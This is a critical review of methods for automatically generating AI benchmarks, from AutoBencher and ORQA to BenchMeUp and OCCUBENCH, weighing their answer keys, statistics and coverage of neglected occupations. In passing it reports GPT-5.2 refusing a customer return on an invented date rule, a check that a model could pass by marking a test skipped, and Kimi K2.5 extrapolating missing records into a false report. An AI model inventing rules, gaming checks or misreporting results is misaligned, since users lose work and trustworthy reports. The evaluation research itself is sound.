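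Even the Fordism result may not show a weakness specific to Fordism. Gemini Pro's rank fell in all three fields, and MMLU is multiple-choice while the generated questions are open-ended. The model may have been worse at giving short open answers, or at phrasing them in a form that GPT-4 accepted. Its fifth place on the human-written science questions counts against this explanation but doesn't rule it out. A fair test would be to put the Fordism questions in multiple-choice form, or give the models open questions on other economic topics, and see whether Gemini Pro's rank recovered.

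### Later search methods

AutoBencher finds one topic per run. Lu, Hu and Clune (2025), in *Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration*, wanted a broad map of what a model can and can't do. Their system keeps an archive of tasks, starting with trivial ones such as repeating a greeting. In each round, the generator is given a random sample of the archive and proposes a new kind of task, written as a program with instructions and a marking rule. It tries the task on the test-taker and adjusts the difficulty. It then compares the task with the most similar ones in the archive and discards it unless it is "interestingly new". The test-taker attempts each remaining task several times, and the system records consistent success as a capability and consistent failure as a weakness.

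When GPT-4o both wrote and attempted the tasks, 5,000 rounds produced 1,330 tasks at about $0.10 each. About a fifth of the proposals were still new at the end. When Claude Sonnet 3.5 wrote the tasks for GPT-4o instead, it produced 2,873, many of them stranger, such as designing a language for a species that communicates by echolocation. The weaknesses found therefore depend partly on which model writes the tasks, and Lu and colleagues recommend using several generators.

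People judged 92.2% of GPT-4o's tasks to be clear and valid. Where a program couldn't check the answer, GPT-4o judged it, and the automatic marks agreed well with human ones. The F1 score, which is 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.86, but it was lower on very difficult tasks. Wrong marks were more often too generous than too harsh, so the system is more likely to miss a real failure than to report a false one.

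Some of the failures are clear, such as when GPT-4o was asked for a cipher that replaces letters with the names of colours and used the names of animals instead. Others are doubtful. In one that Lu and colleagues present as a surprising failure to follow simple steps, GPT-4o had to reverse the words of "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog", capitalise each word, and replace "dog" with "cat". It left "Dog" in place, but the second step had already changed "dog" to "Dog", so a program that followed the instructions literally would do the same.

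One task featured as a success is also flawed. GPT-4o had to identify a solid from three views. Read literally, the front view is seven units high, with a square four units high under a triangle three units high, but the side view is only five units high. No solid fits both views, yet GPT-4o's answer, a square pyramid, counted as correct. People reading quickly could easily miss such faults, so the true share of valid tasks is probably below 92%.

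Garg, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *InfoSynth*, dropped model scores from the definition of novelty altogether. They convert the text of each programming problem into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that similar problems get similar numbers. If p describes how the old problems are spread over this space and q how the new ones are, then

novelty = ∫ q(x) log(q(x)/p(x)) dx

This quantity, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is large when the new problems are concentrated where there are few old ones. The program estimates it by comparing each new problem's distance to nearby old problems with its distance to nearby new ones. This takes little computation because it doesn't require testing any models on the problems.

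GPT-4o then makes new problems by altering or combining existing ones. It writes a solution and tests for each problem, runs them, and revises them until the solution passes or it reaches the limit on attempts. Garg and colleagues checked 100 problems by hand in each of the six sets they generated and found 96 to 98% correct. So running code can produce good answer keys, as it did in AutoBencher's maths tests.

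This method tends to exclude problems too hard for GPT-4o, because GPT-4o must solve each problem before it can enter the set. When Garg and colleagues had GPT-4o alter simple Python problems with the sole aim of making them harder, 219 of 1,007 passed this filter. (Their table labels these as the problems removed, but the reported pass rates only work out if they are the ones kept.) They also found that the filtering made the sets less novel, which they attribute to GPT-4o having more trouble with unfamiliar problems. A search that discards whatever the generator can't solve will miss any weakness the generator shares with the models being tested.

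Unusual problems are not necessarily hard. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 70.9% of the original Python problems and 64.8% of one generated set. It solved 74.7% of another version of that set, for which the program had kept the candidates least like the existing problems. Selecting for this kind of novelty helps avoid questions that a model has memorised, but it can't show where models fail.

*ArenaBencher* (2025) stays even closer to existing tests. It prompts a model with a benchmark item to write new ones that test the same capability at a similar difficulty. This could refresh a leaked benchmark, but it could not produce items for a task that no benchmark covers.

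The three systems that search more widely differ in what they count as new and in the models they tested:

| System | Generator | Test-takers | What counts as new |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoBencher (Li and colleagues) | GPT-4 | 17 models, including GPT-4, Claude 3, Gemini Pro and Llama 3 | An unexpected ranking of models |
| Automated Capability Discovery (Lu and colleagues) | GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 3.5 | GPT-4o, Llama 3-8B | A task that the generator finds interestingly different |
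| InfoSynth (Garg and colleagues) | GPT-4o | Two small Qwen2.5 models, GPT-4.1-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, o4-mini | Text unlike that of existing problems |

The newest model tested, o4-mini, dates from April 2025, so none of the three studies shows whether such a search can still find failures in the best models of late 2026. The models that write the questions have also improved, and a newer one might not have written the garbled question about carbon.

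Only AutoBencher requires a topic to be important, and it measures importance mostly by Wikipedia views. Its formula would work just as well with another list of salient topics, such as the job families that benchmarks neglect. The generator would then need documents about those jobs, because Wikipedia covers payroll in far less detail than topics like the Permian extinction.

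## Writing items from documents: the example of neglected occupations

A common objection to generated tests is that a model can't write a test it couldn't pass itself. The generator can't write an answer key for questions it can't answer, and if it can answer them, other strong models probably can too. For example, the GPT-4 exam of 2023 was easy for both GPT-4 and ChatGPT.

### Giving the generator more information than the test-taker

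The objection assumes that the generator and the test-taker know the same things. Liu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *SPICE*, call this "information symmetry", and they remove it by giving the generator a document. SPICE is a method for training models, not a benchmark, but it shows the idea clearly because one model plays both roles. It reads a document, writes a question and takes the answer from the text. Then it has to answer the question without the document. The reward for writing a question is

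reward = exp(−(p(1 − p) − 0.25)² ÷ 0.02)

where p is the share of attempts that match the key. The reward is 1 when p is one half, but only 0.04 when the model always or never matches the key. A question with a wrong key therefore earns almost nothing, whereas in AutoBencher it would have raised the score. Liu and colleagues also froze a copy of the model early in training and gave it questions written by later versions. Its pass rate fell from 55% to 35%, so a model with a document can write questions that a close relative mostly fails.

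Models could also fail such questions because the questions make no sense. Giving the model the document along with the questions can test for this. In an experiment for *Adaptive-Policy Distillation* (2026), GPT-5.4 wrote about 100 questions on each of several documents. On one set, the older model Llama-3.1 scored 0.15 out of 1 without the document and 0.76 with it. Most of the questions were therefore answerable, and Llama had lacked the information.

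This is a good reply to the objection when the test is about knowledge. It is much weaker for skills. A document can supply the legal noise limit in a slaughterhouse, but it won't make the generator much better at drafting a contract or at recognising a good one. (Writing tests is partly a skill of its own: Zheng, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *BenchBench*, found a rank correlation of only about 0.37 between how well models design tests and how well they answer them.)

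A generator can also make a test hard without a document, by inventing the data. Del Rio-Chanona and Einsiedler (2025), in *Self-Building Benchmarks*, had a model write practical exams for office jobs from the one-line task descriptions in O\*NET. For a tax preparer, it would invent the test materials and write an answer key and a program to mark the answers. The leading models had median scores of 65 to 79% and were especially weak at financial calculations. But the main check on the key was whether the marking program gave it full marks. The same model wrote both, so a mistake made in both would pass. The method also suited few tasks: of 2,058 core tasks in business, computing and management, only 149 (7%) could be examined with text alone and no tools.

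### From an occupation to a finished item

Documents reach further, because regulators and professional bodies publish rules for many kinds of work, including physical work. Krishnan, Chang and Nagaraj (2026), in *ORQA*, turned such rules into a test of occupational knowledge. Their pipeline works as follows:

1. The researchers start with the wage bill of each US occupation, which is the number of workers times their average pay. They divide the items among job families in proportion to wage bills and begin with the largest occupations in each.
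2. For each occupation, they draw up a list of approved publishers from the official sources that O\*NET names. The list for nurses includes nursing associations, state licensing boards and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The pipeline searches only these publishers' sites. It skips research papers even there, because a nurse is accountable for following a professional rule but not for knowing the result of a study.
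3. GPT-4o reads each document in short stretches and fills in *evidence cards*. A card contains one to three consecutive sentences, copied word for word, and names the task and the occupation they concern.
4. GPT-4o turns each card into a question with six options. The key has to follow from the quoted sentences, and the wrong options come from the same document. The last two options are always "All of the above" and "None of the above".
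5. The item goes through nine automated checks, most of them by Claude Haiku 4.5, so that GPT-4o doesn't approve its own work. An item that fails goes back for rewriting and then rejoins the checks where it left off.

Some of the checks cover form, such as whether the options are similar in length and whether any two mean the same thing. Others test whether the key follows from the quotation, whether exactly one option is right, and whether general knowledge is enough to rule out the wrong ones. The pipeline also rejects any item that three cheaper models all answer correctly, which makes the finished test harder.

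In one item for veterinarians, the evidence card quotes a guideline from OSHA, the US workplace safety agency, that certain anaesthetic gases should not exceed two parts per million (ppm) over a sampling period of up to an hour. The question is what a vet should do about the concentration of these gases when anaesthetising a large animal. The answer marked correct is to keep the concentration from exceeding 2 ppm over one hour. The wrong options include 3 ppm over four hours and 5 ppm over one hour.

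Another wrong option is to keep the concentration below 1 ppm over two hours. Anyone who did that would also satisfy the key, because if the average over two hours is below 1 ppm, the average over any hour within them must be below 2 ppm. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro chose this option, if the options appear in their original order. They didn't reproduce OSHA's number, but a vet who followed their answer would have been within the limit. The check for a single right answer didn't catch this, probably because it compares the options with the quotation and not with what would happen in the clinic.

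Two people graded a sample of early items, and they agreed with the automated checks on whether an item was good only about 67% of the time. If the people and the program each approved half of the items and disagreed on a third of the total, the people would reject a third of the items that the program passed. They objected mostly to answers that the source didn't fully support, wrong options that were too easy to rule out, and keys made unclear by vague words such as "appropriate". Krishnan and colleagues reply that a key is correct if it follows from the quotation, whatever anyone thinks of the item's quality. But a model decides whether it follows, and the veterinary item shows that a key can match its source while another option is also defensible.

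The finished test has 480 items for 116 occupations, drawn from 187 websites. All but ten of the occupations have at least three items. Krishnan and colleagues say that the test covers all 21 major job families, but the official classification has 23. The missing two are the military and healthcare support, which includes home health aides. The number of items in each family also seems to have depended more on the supply of documents than on total wages. Scientists have 52 items and managers have 21, although managers earn far more in total. Food preparation and serving, which employs millions of people, has one item.

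### Scores

Fifteen models answered every item three times, without the documents or a web connection. Random guessing would score 16.7%. In a separate open-ended version, the models saw only the question and wrote a short answer. Three judges, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, compared it with the key and took a majority vote. These are the results for the best three:

| Model | Multiple choice | Open-ended | Multiple choice, weighted by wage bill |
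|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 62.4% | 53.1% | 66.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 60.3% | 54.2% | 64.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 58.7% | 50.6% | 63.4% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 56.2% on multiple choice, and GPT-3.5 Turbo came last with 33.3%. GPT-5.4 was the newest OpenAI model in the comparison, so the results predate GPT-5.5, GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4.

GPT-4o's score is the most relevant to the objection that a generator can only ask what it already knows. GPT-4o wrote all the items but got only 43.5% of them right. Allowing for lucky guesses, it knew about a third of the answers. Rejecting easy items lowered the score somewhat, but if the objection were right, the score should have been close to 100%.

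With web search, the leading models' scores rose to 78–80% on multiple-choice questions and 71–73% on open-ended ones. Search cut their multiple-choice errors by about half.

Scores varied widely between kinds of work. The leading models scored 78–80% on items for healthcare practitioners, 44–46% for installation, maintenance and repair, and 36–43% for office and administrative support. GPT-5.4 answered every question for financial managers correctly and none for actuaries, sheet metal workers, or fish and game wardens. Each of these occupations has three or four items, so chance may explain part of the contrast.

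Averaged over all the models, accuracy was 48.1% for digital occupations and 47.6% for the others, so models don't seem to know the written rules of physical jobs any worse than those of desk jobs. The test also covers work where AI is little used, since about 39% of its items belong to occupations in which Anthropic has recorded no use of Claude.

Models from rival companies failed on nearly the same items. Across the test, GPT-5.4's right and wrong answers correlated at 0.94 with those of Claude Opus 4.6. On 40% of the items, the fifteen models together were right at most a fifth of the time, about the rate expected from guessing. The rules may be too obscure for any company's training data to have covered them well, but wrong answer keys would produce the same pattern.

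### One airline's boarding pay

One item for flight attendants is about boarding pay when a flight is late and the passengers get off and board again. The answer comes from the labour contract of GoJet, a regional airline that flies for United. Models did very badly on it from memory but well with web search, which let them find the contract.

GoJet has just over 150 flight attendants, who ratified a new contract on August 14, 2025, according to their union's announcement, *United Express GoJet Flight Attendants Ratify New Contract* (AFA, 2025). The union says the contract includes a "trigger" for the first contractual boarding pay at a regional airline. Earlier contracts presumably had no such trigger, so the question probably comes from this one. The latest training cutoff that Krishnan and colleagues list for any of their models is June 2025, before ratification, so none of the models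 could have memorised the final text.

Other airlines have different rules. US airlines traditionally paid nothing for boarding time, according to ABC News' *American Airlines flight attendants ratify contract*, which reports a deal covering about 28,000 attendants at American. That contract, set out in APFA's *2024 CBA Section 3 Compensation* (2024), pays attendants half their hourly rate for boarding, and pays it again if all the passengers get off and reboard. One of ORQA's checks removes wording that gives away the source. If it removed GoJet's name from the question, the item would have no single right answer, and a model that correctly gave American's rule could be marked wrong.

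A model that misses this question shows at most a gap in memorised facts, which a web search fills, rather than a weakness at the occupation. An excellent flight attendant at another airline would probably miss it too, and one at GoJet might well have to look it up. If the question doesn't name the airline, a wrong answer doesn't even show a gap in memorised facts. A model that had the contract in front of it and still miscalculated what an attendant was owed would show a weakness at something the job requires.

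Some of the other hard items are more central to the job. One is about what tool and die makers should check before inching the ram of a punch press (moving it a little at a time). A worker at the press needs to know this on the spot, and the answer presumably doesn't depend on the employer. Another item, about the exposure limit for sudden loud noises in slaughterhouse work, is somewhere in between. The limit protects everyone who works there, but a safety officer is more likely than a meat packer to need the exact figure.

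So the closed-book score mixes knowledge that workers have in memory with details that anyone would look up. The score with web search is a better guide to how a model would do at work, since most people who ask a model about their job can give it a search tool. Even with search, the leading models missed about a fifth of the items. They may have failed to find the right document or misread it, or the item may be faulty. Giving them the evidence card with each question would help to separate these cases. If a model still can't find the answer when given the relevant sentences, either it misread them or the item is faulty, and a person could soon tell which.

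Krishnan and colleagues also looked for signs that the models had memorised the documents. Among the 219 items they could date, fourteen of the fifteen models did at least as well on those from documents published after the model's training cutoff as on those from earlier ones, which they take as evidence against memorisation. But they had to guess 133 of the dates from the website that hosted the document, and for GPT-5.4 only three items came from later documents. A new document may also repeat an old rule. If OSHA puts a limit from the 1990s into a 2026 leaflet, every model could already have learned it. So a recent document doesn't necessarily give the generator information that the test-taker lacks.

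### Good overall rankings, doubtful profiles

To see whether ORQA's results hold up elsewhere, Krishnan and colleagues compared them with results from GDPval, the expert-written test of office work. The rank correlation was 0.90 for the five models tested on both, which means the two rankings differ only in the order of one neighbouring pair. The correlation was 0.92 for eleven models on another version of GDPval, run by the testing firm Artificial Analysis.

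These figures suggest that the items aren't mostly nonsense, but they don't show that the test can tell which occupations a model is bad at. ORQA and GDPval share nine occupations, so it is possible to check. GDPval's results for them fall into three bands:

| Models' results in GDPval | Occupations | Average score on ORQA |
|---|---|---|
| High | Financial advisers, lawyers, real estate agents | 46% |
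| Middle | Industrial engineers, mechanical engineers, software developers, financial managers, real estate brokers | 63% |
| Low | Nurse practitioners | 83% |

Krishnan and colleagues see agreement in direction here, but the averages run the opposite way. Nine occupations with three to nine items each are far too little data to conclude that models know least about the jobs they do best, but they also don't support using ORQA to find the jobs that models do badly. Krishnan and colleagues suggest that the mismatches arise because ORQA items require one specific provision, while GDPval tasks require a long piece of work. A model could draft a sound lease without remembering which section of the state code governs deposits.

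*YourBench* (2025), a free tool that writes a test from any documents the user supplies, has the same problem. Several models write questions and back each answer with quotations from the document. A program then drops items whose quotations don't closely match the text and merges questions that are nearly the same. This catches invented quotations but not genuine ones that fail to support the answer, which ORQA's first check is meant to catch. Twenty trained annotators assessed about 2,000 of the questions and found roughly 85% of them clear and answerable from the document. OpenAI's o3-mini had the highest share, at 96%, but its questions were less varied than those of most other models.

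*YourBench* also reports an attempt to reproduce parts of MMLU. For each of seven subjects, the tool wrote multiple-choice questions from a few Wikipedia pages, at a total cost of under $15. Ranked by their average score over the subjects, the models came out in exactly the same order as on MMLU. But across 56 model-subject pairs, the rank correlation between the MMLU and generated-test scores was only 0.30. A buyer could have used the generated test to pick the best model overall, but not to find out whether that model was weaker in anatomy or astronomy. A test for neglected occupations has to detect this kind of weakness in a particular subject.

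Krishnan and colleagues made another version of their test from questions on online forums where people discuss their work, using the answer with the most votes as the key. On the official items, many models scored above 90% for electricians, and the three leading models scored zero for sheet metal workers. On the forum items, no model scored above 73% for electricians, and several scored 67% for sheet metal workers. Each of these forum scores comes from five items or fewer, so luck may explain much of the reversal. Still, the supposed weakness in sheet metal work did not appear on the forum items.

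### Work that nobody has written down

Krishnan and colleagues treat a right answer as agreement with a particular source, which doesn't show that the model would make the right decision at work. A good nurse or electrician knows much that isn't in any rulebook, such as which patient to see first or when a wall is likely to hide old wiring. ORQA also has no back-and-forth with a user, so it can't show whether a model would ask for a detail it needed.

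The method requires public, machine-readable documents. Farming, fishing and forestry have three items in total, which Krishnan and colleagues attribute to a shortage of such documents. A test made this way will therefore tend to miss occupations with few published rules, which may be the ones models know least about.

The forum version is much broader, with 1,444 items for 758 occupations. People on forums ask about problems they actually have, which is an advantage over a rulebook. But the most popular answer can be wrong, and an average of fewer than two items per occupation is too few to draw conclusions about most of them.

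Employers could fill some of the gaps with their own manuals. *YourBench* accepts private documents, and its developers mention a project that uses it on specialised material about agriculture. A test built from one employer's manuals would measure knowledge of that employer's rules, which may be what the employer wants. For example, the GoJet question is a poor item for flight attendants in general but would be a good one for GoJet's payroll office.

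## Tasks checked by running code or by simulated workplaces

Many kinds of work have no rulebook to supply an answer key, but a marking rule can come from three other sources. A program can make up a problem and compute the answer. An agent can find a real problem that somebody has already solved, along with a program that confirms the solution. Or a model can simulate a workplace, and a judge can mark what the test-taker did there.

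### Problems with computed answers

Making up problems with a program is called *procedural generation*, and the old arithmetic template X + Y = ? is a simple case. *REASONING GYM* (Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues, 2025) provides over 100 generators for algebra, logic, games and other subjects, each with adjustable settings and a program that checks the answers. In one task, the model must list the numbers in a square grid in spiral order, clockwise from the top left. For a 3 × 3 grid with rows 3 1 3, 2 4 9 and 1 0 8, the program computes the correct answer, 3 1 3 9 8 0 1 2 4. Because each grid is newly generated, a model can't have memorised the answer.

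Answer keys computed this way are very reliable, and researchers can check them by writing a second program. *ArgGYM* (Deveci, Tan Çalık and colleagues, 2026) generates problems about arguments in which new information can overturn a conclusion. The researchers compared its answers with those of a separately written program across 11,400 evaluations. Marking with the second program changed no model's overall score by more than 0.1 points.

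The wording of an item can still be wrong. In a sample item from *REASONING GYM*, the test-taker has to find a path across a map. The instructions call for a list of directions, but the next sentence asks for "the length of the shortest path". The answer key is "up right right", so a model that answered "3" would presumably be marked wrong. If the sentence about length is part of the template, every item from that generator has the same fault.

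Scores on hard settings can also be misleading, because these settings often just make a problem longer. When Stojanovski and colleagues moved from easy to hard settings, the accuracy of o3-mini, an OpenAI model from early 2025, fell by 34 points on graph problems and 72 on reading code. They conclude that models have "shallow competencies". In their spiral task, though, the easy grids are 2 to 10 numbers wide and the hard ones 25 to 50. A 50-by-50 grid has 2,500 numbers, so a model that understood spirals and copied each number correctly 99.9% of the time would still get the whole list right only about 8% of the time. Its low score would reflect a weakness at copying long lists.

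### Tuning a template

Dsouza, Vishwakarma and colleagues (2025), in *Automating Benchmark Design*, have a model choose the settings. The user of their system, BeTaL, names a target accuracy, such as 25%, and the system looks for settings that produce it. In one of their templates, the test-taker gets two numbers and has to find operations that lead from the first to the second. The possible operations are adding, subtracting, multiplying, dividing, squaring and taking the square root. The first four combine a number with itself, so adding turns 3 into 6 and subtracting turns it into 0. BeTaL works on this template as follows:

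1. A designer model reads the description, the allowed settings and the target. It picks three operations, a length of 5 to 10 steps, the range of starting numbers and a limit on repeats.
2. A program generates ten problems with those settings. Suppose the designer picked adding, squaring and square roots, with five steps. The program might start at 2, add (4), add (8), square (64), take the root (8) and square again (64). The problem is then to get from 2 to 64.
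3. The test-taker proposes a sequence of operations, and a program runs them to see whether they end at 64.
4. The designer sees the accuracy and changes the settings. After ten rounds, BeTaL keeps the settings that came closest to the target.

In this example, adding twice and squaring once gives 64, so a problem built from five steps needs only three. Subtraction would make things worse, because once it has produced a zero, adding, squaring and taking the root all leave the zero in place, so a single subtraction solves the problem. Dsouza and colleagues mention such "degenerate solutions", and this template missed its target by the widest margin when they asked for hard problems.

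With GPT-5 as designer and o4-mini as test-taker, BeTaL missed the target accuracy by an average of 9 points on the arithmetic template, 5 on one about moving objects on a grid, and 13 on one about airline customer service. A partly random search that reused good settings missed by 13, 8 and 21 points, about one and a half times as much. That is a smaller gap than the two- to fourfold improvement the paper reports over its baselines. Each experiment was run only three times, and the margins of error are wide.

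A low score isn't evidence of a weakness if the designer tuned the test to produce it, as when o4-mini scores 25% because the designer aimed for 25%. The test's settings are more informative, since they can show, for example, how many moves a model can follow before it loses track of an object.

BeTaL also needs someone to write the template, which is the hard part for a neglected task. In the airline template, a program compares the final booking database with the one the correct actions would have produced. When Claude Opus 4.1 proposed new settings for this template, such as how cooperative the customer is, people still had to program them. With these settings, BeTaL came close to the medium and hard difficulty targets but missed the easier ones by up to 24 points, compared with 16 for the settings people had designed.

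### Do puzzles predict real tasks?

Problems with computed answers can show where a model fails, but few jobs require some of these tasks, such as reading out numbers in a spiral. In *Game2Real-Bench*, Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested whether scores on such puzzles predict performance on more useful tasks. They gave 25 models 1,000 program-generated visual games and 400 questions about real images and videos, including some about the steps of assembling IKEA furniture. They matched the two sets by the kind of reasoning required. The models' scores on the two sets had a correlation of 0.935.

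This is good evidence that the games aren't arbitrary. But the models range from very small ones to some of the best of 2026, which makes a high correlation easy to get. The results for particular skills are less consistent. GPT-5.6 Sol beat Gemini 3.1 Pro at noticing fine visual detail by 18 points on the games but lost to it by 9 points on the real images. A developer who relied on the games would have concluded that Gemini needed more work than GPT-5.6 Sol.

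### Real problems, packaged to run

One way to make sure that a task is realistic is to take it from real work. Bouzenia and Pradel (2026), in *BenchMeUp*, automated this for software. A researcher describes the test they want, such as one in which models repair real bugs in popular Java projects. The system then works in four phases:

1. A model turns the description into exact search rules and a plan for building the items. "Popular", for instance, became at least 100 stars on GitHub, the site where programmers share code.
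2. Search agents look for suitable cases. For the repair test, these are changes that fixed a bug and also added or modified a test. One was called "Fix bug with observation identifier becoming too long".
3. Construction agents separate the fix from the test, so that the program has its bug back. They write scripts to build the program and run the test, which must fail with the bug and pass with the original fix.
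4. The system packages the items so that the same commands work on all of them, and runs each one again.

In the third phase, the system repeats the agents' work in a fresh container, an isolated environment with nothing left over from earlier attempts. This step was essential, since 108 of the finished items had failed there at least once. Often the build depended on something the agent had installed on its own machine but left out of the item.

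Bouzenia and Pradel asked agents to build 50 items for each of four tasks: repairing bugs, writing tests that reproduce reported problems, finding compiler settings that make a program run faster, and fixing warnings from a code checker. The agents built 198 of the 200 items, at an average of 36 minutes and $0.79 each. People still had to write the four task descriptions, which average about 1,300 words.

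Existing tools could run on 189 of the 198 items. Bouzenia and Pradel then compared every item with its source, the description and the expected result, and 180 met all their criteria. Eleven of the 18 failures were in the task of reproducing reported problems. Some came from projects that were less active than the description required, and in others the test didn't both fail before the fix and pass after it.

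They also inspected 40 items by hand and judged 37 valid. In two of the other three, the construction agent had made up its own description of the problem instead of using the original report. In the third, the test was unrelated to the report. Six of the 40 also had a faulty overall check. For example, a model could pass by marking the test to be skipped, because then no test failed. The simpler commands for running the tests caught this.

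For comparison, Codex, OpenAI's general coding agent, received the same descriptions, and only 10 of its 200 items met all the criteria. The comparison is somewhat unfair because Codex ran entirely on a cheap DeepSeek model, while BenchMeUp used that model only for construction and the much stronger Claude Opus 5 for planning and searching. However, weaker searching doesn't explain why only 30 of the 91 Codex items that had all their files could be built, while rebuilding every item in a fresh container probably does.

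An item that passes these checks comes from a real problem, and the original fix solves it. The checks don't show that the test accepts every good solution or rejects every bad one. They also don't show that the bugs are typical, since the search skips fixes that came without a test.

The bigger limitation is that the method needs a public archive of problems with solutions that a program can check. GitHub is such an archive, but law firms and hospitals don't publish anything like it. So BenchMeUp could fill gaps within software, such as compiler settings, but software is already the field that existing benchmarks cover best.

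### When agents invent the tasks too

Agents have done much worse when they had to write both the problems and the checks. In *EVALBUILDER*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had five models build cheap substitutes for two expensive benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified (500 software problems) and Terminal-Bench 2.1 (89 command-line tasks). Each builder had 16 hours to write about 50 tasks and a program to mark them. It could see how seven models had done on the original benchmark, and it tested its own tasks on those seven and revised them to bring the ranking closer to the original. Zhu and colleagues then tested each finished substitute on the same seven models and three new ones.

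This table shows how often each substitute ranked a pair of models in the same order as the original benchmark. A random ranking would do so 50% of the time on average.

| Builder | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 69% | 60% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 62% | 40% |
| GLM-5.2 | 49% | 57% |
| GPT-5.4 | 47% | 62% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 44% | 43% |

Half of the substitutes did worse than chance. Even the best result, 69%, isn't clearly better than chance. A random ranking of ten models would do as well about one time in thirteen, and this was the best of ten attempts. Claude Opus 4.7 was also one of the three new models, so it helped to decide its own rank. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's substitute for SWE-bench failed most clearly. It ordered 70% of the pairs correctly among the seven models it was tuned on, but only 14% of the pairs that included a new model.

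Zhu and colleagues conclude that the substitutes are far from reliable. A sound set of tasks could also fail this check, because closely matched models may rank differently on any two tests. But the builders could compare their work with a trusted benchmark. Someone writing a test for a neglected task has no such benchmark, and could produce an equally bad test without any sign that anything was wrong.

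### A model that plays the workplace

Most workplaces have no public archive and won't let researchers test agents on real patients or customers. In *OCCUBENCH*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) therefore used a language model to simulate the workplace's computer system. The benchmark covers 100 scenarios in ten industries, including emergency triage, customs processing and fish farming.

In one scenario, the test-taker runs a delivery vehicle. The simulator, Gemini 3 Flash, starts from a *configuration* with four parts:

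- instructions on how the simulated system behaves and how to format its replies
- a list of tools that the test-taker can use, such as one that recharges the battery and one that moves the vehicle
- the starting state, such as the packages on board and a battery at 28%
- notes on what each part of the state means and how it should change.

Each time the test-taker uses a tool, the simulator works out what happens:

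(new state, reply) = f(current state, action; configuration)

Here f is the language model. No database holds the state, so the simulator has to track it from the conversation so far. At the end, a judge compares the record of the test-taker's actions with a *rubric*, a list of the task's requirements. The majority of several such judgments decides the result.

In the delivery task, the battery had to stay above 15%. Claude Opus 4.6 recharged before setting off and arrived with 82%. DeepSeek V3.2 set off at 28%, arrived with 12.5% and failed. Opus was more careful, and the task seems to have rewarded the right behaviour. But the same trip used 18 points of battery in one run and 15.5 in the other, because the simulator made up the figure each time. With a figure of 12, DeepSeek would have passed. None of the tools let the model look up how much power the trip would need, as a real dispatcher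 probably could.

Models also wrote the tasks. For each scenario, the pipeline used 16 subtopics, each with a reference document covering the terms, procedures and unusual cases of the work. These documents were created for the benchmark, unlike the published rules quoted in ORQA. The pipeline then attempted each task several times, with and without a model solution, and dropped those it always or never solved. The remaining 382 tasks take about 16 tool calls each.

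### Differences between industries

Of the 15 models tested, GPT-5.2 did best, completing 79.6% of the tasks, ahead of Gemini 3.1 Pro (72.3%) and Claude Opus 4.6 (71.5%). Newer models have since overtaken all three. Average scores were highest in business (70.1%) and public service (69.4%), and lowest in education (57.6%) and transport (56.2%). Hu and colleagues suggest that business tasks follow well-documented procedures, while transport tasks require meeting many constraints at once. The gap could also partly come from the pipeline, which kept the hardest usable version of each task and may have made tasks harder in some fields than in others.

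They also conclude that each model has its own profile of strengths, and advise organisations to choose a model by industry. The samples are too small to support this. In commerce, for example, Qwen 3.5 Plus scored 81% and GPT-5.2 scored 67%. These percentages imply 36 commerce tasks, of which Qwen solved 29 and GPT-5.2 solved 24, a difference that could easily be luck. Healthcare seems to have had 21 tasks and science only 16.

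Hu and colleagues got a more convincing result by having the simulator return occasional faults, which would be hard to do in a real workplace. Across nine models, the average score fell from 67.5% to 62.6% when the faults came with error messages, and to 53.4% when the simulator left out data without warning. One task was to work out whether a building with 15 flats earned enough to meet the terms of a loan, but the system returned records for only two. Claude Opus 4.6 and Kimi K2.5 both requested the records again. The fault happened to have ended for Opus, which got the full list. Kimi got the same two records, extrapolated from them to the other 13 flats, and wrongly reported that the building met the terms. That extrapolation would be a serious mistake in any real office.

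### Why a strong agent can be a poor simulator

To see how much the results depend on the simulator, Hu and colleagues ran eight of the models again with Qwen 3.5 Plus and GPT-5.2 playing the workplace:

| Test-taker | Gemini 3 Flash as simulator | Qwen 3.5 Plus as simulator | GPT-5.2 as simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 79.6% | 74.3% | 42.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 72.3% | 68.6% | 28.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 71.5% | 66.2% | 33.5% |
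| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 69.9% | 61.8% | 28.3% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 69.6% | 65.2% | 29.6% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 64.1% | 52.4% | 23.0% |
| GLM-5 | 62.6% | 64.1% | 23.6% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 53.9% | 54.7% | 25.4% |

GPT-5.2 did best when tested on the tasks but was by far the worst at simulating the workplaces. When it simulated an emergency department, it invented two empty rooms. Opus put a patient in one of them and failed, because the rubric required the room that another patient had just left. In a task that involved passing on an urgent support ticket, GPT-5.2 left the only suitable specialist off the staff list, so Opus gave the ticket to a manager.

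In another task, a customer wanted to return a damaged product with a hazardous battery. GPT-5.2 refused because the 30-day return period had ended. Both simulators had reported that limit and a delivery date in 2023, and GPT-5.2 treated the current year as 2026. Hu and colleagues count the refusal as an invented rule because the task didn't call for a date check, but a real returns system might well have refused too.

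This case suggests why a good agent can be a poor simulator. An agent has to draw conclusions that nobody has spelled out, such as that an old order is too late to return, while a simulator has to stick to the configuration even where it is implausible. GPT-5.2 was also at a disadvantage because the pipeline had built and checked the tasks with Gemini 3 Flash, so the rubrics fit the way Gemini simulates the workplace. That can't be the whole explanation, though, because Qwen had the same disadvantage and scored only slightly lower than Gemini.

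Agreement on rankings is weak evidence that a simulator is good. Hu and colleagues consider the rankings reliable when the simulator is capable, because 24 of the 28 pairs of models (85.7%) came out in the same order with Gemini and Qwen. But by the scores in the table, 21 of the 28 pairs (75%) also came out in the same order with Gemini and GPT-5.2, even though GPT-5.2 made most of the tasks fail. The scores themselves depend much more on the simulator. Kimi K2.5 failed 36% of the tasks with one simulator, 48% with another and 77% with the third, so none of these figures is simply its failure rate at professional work.

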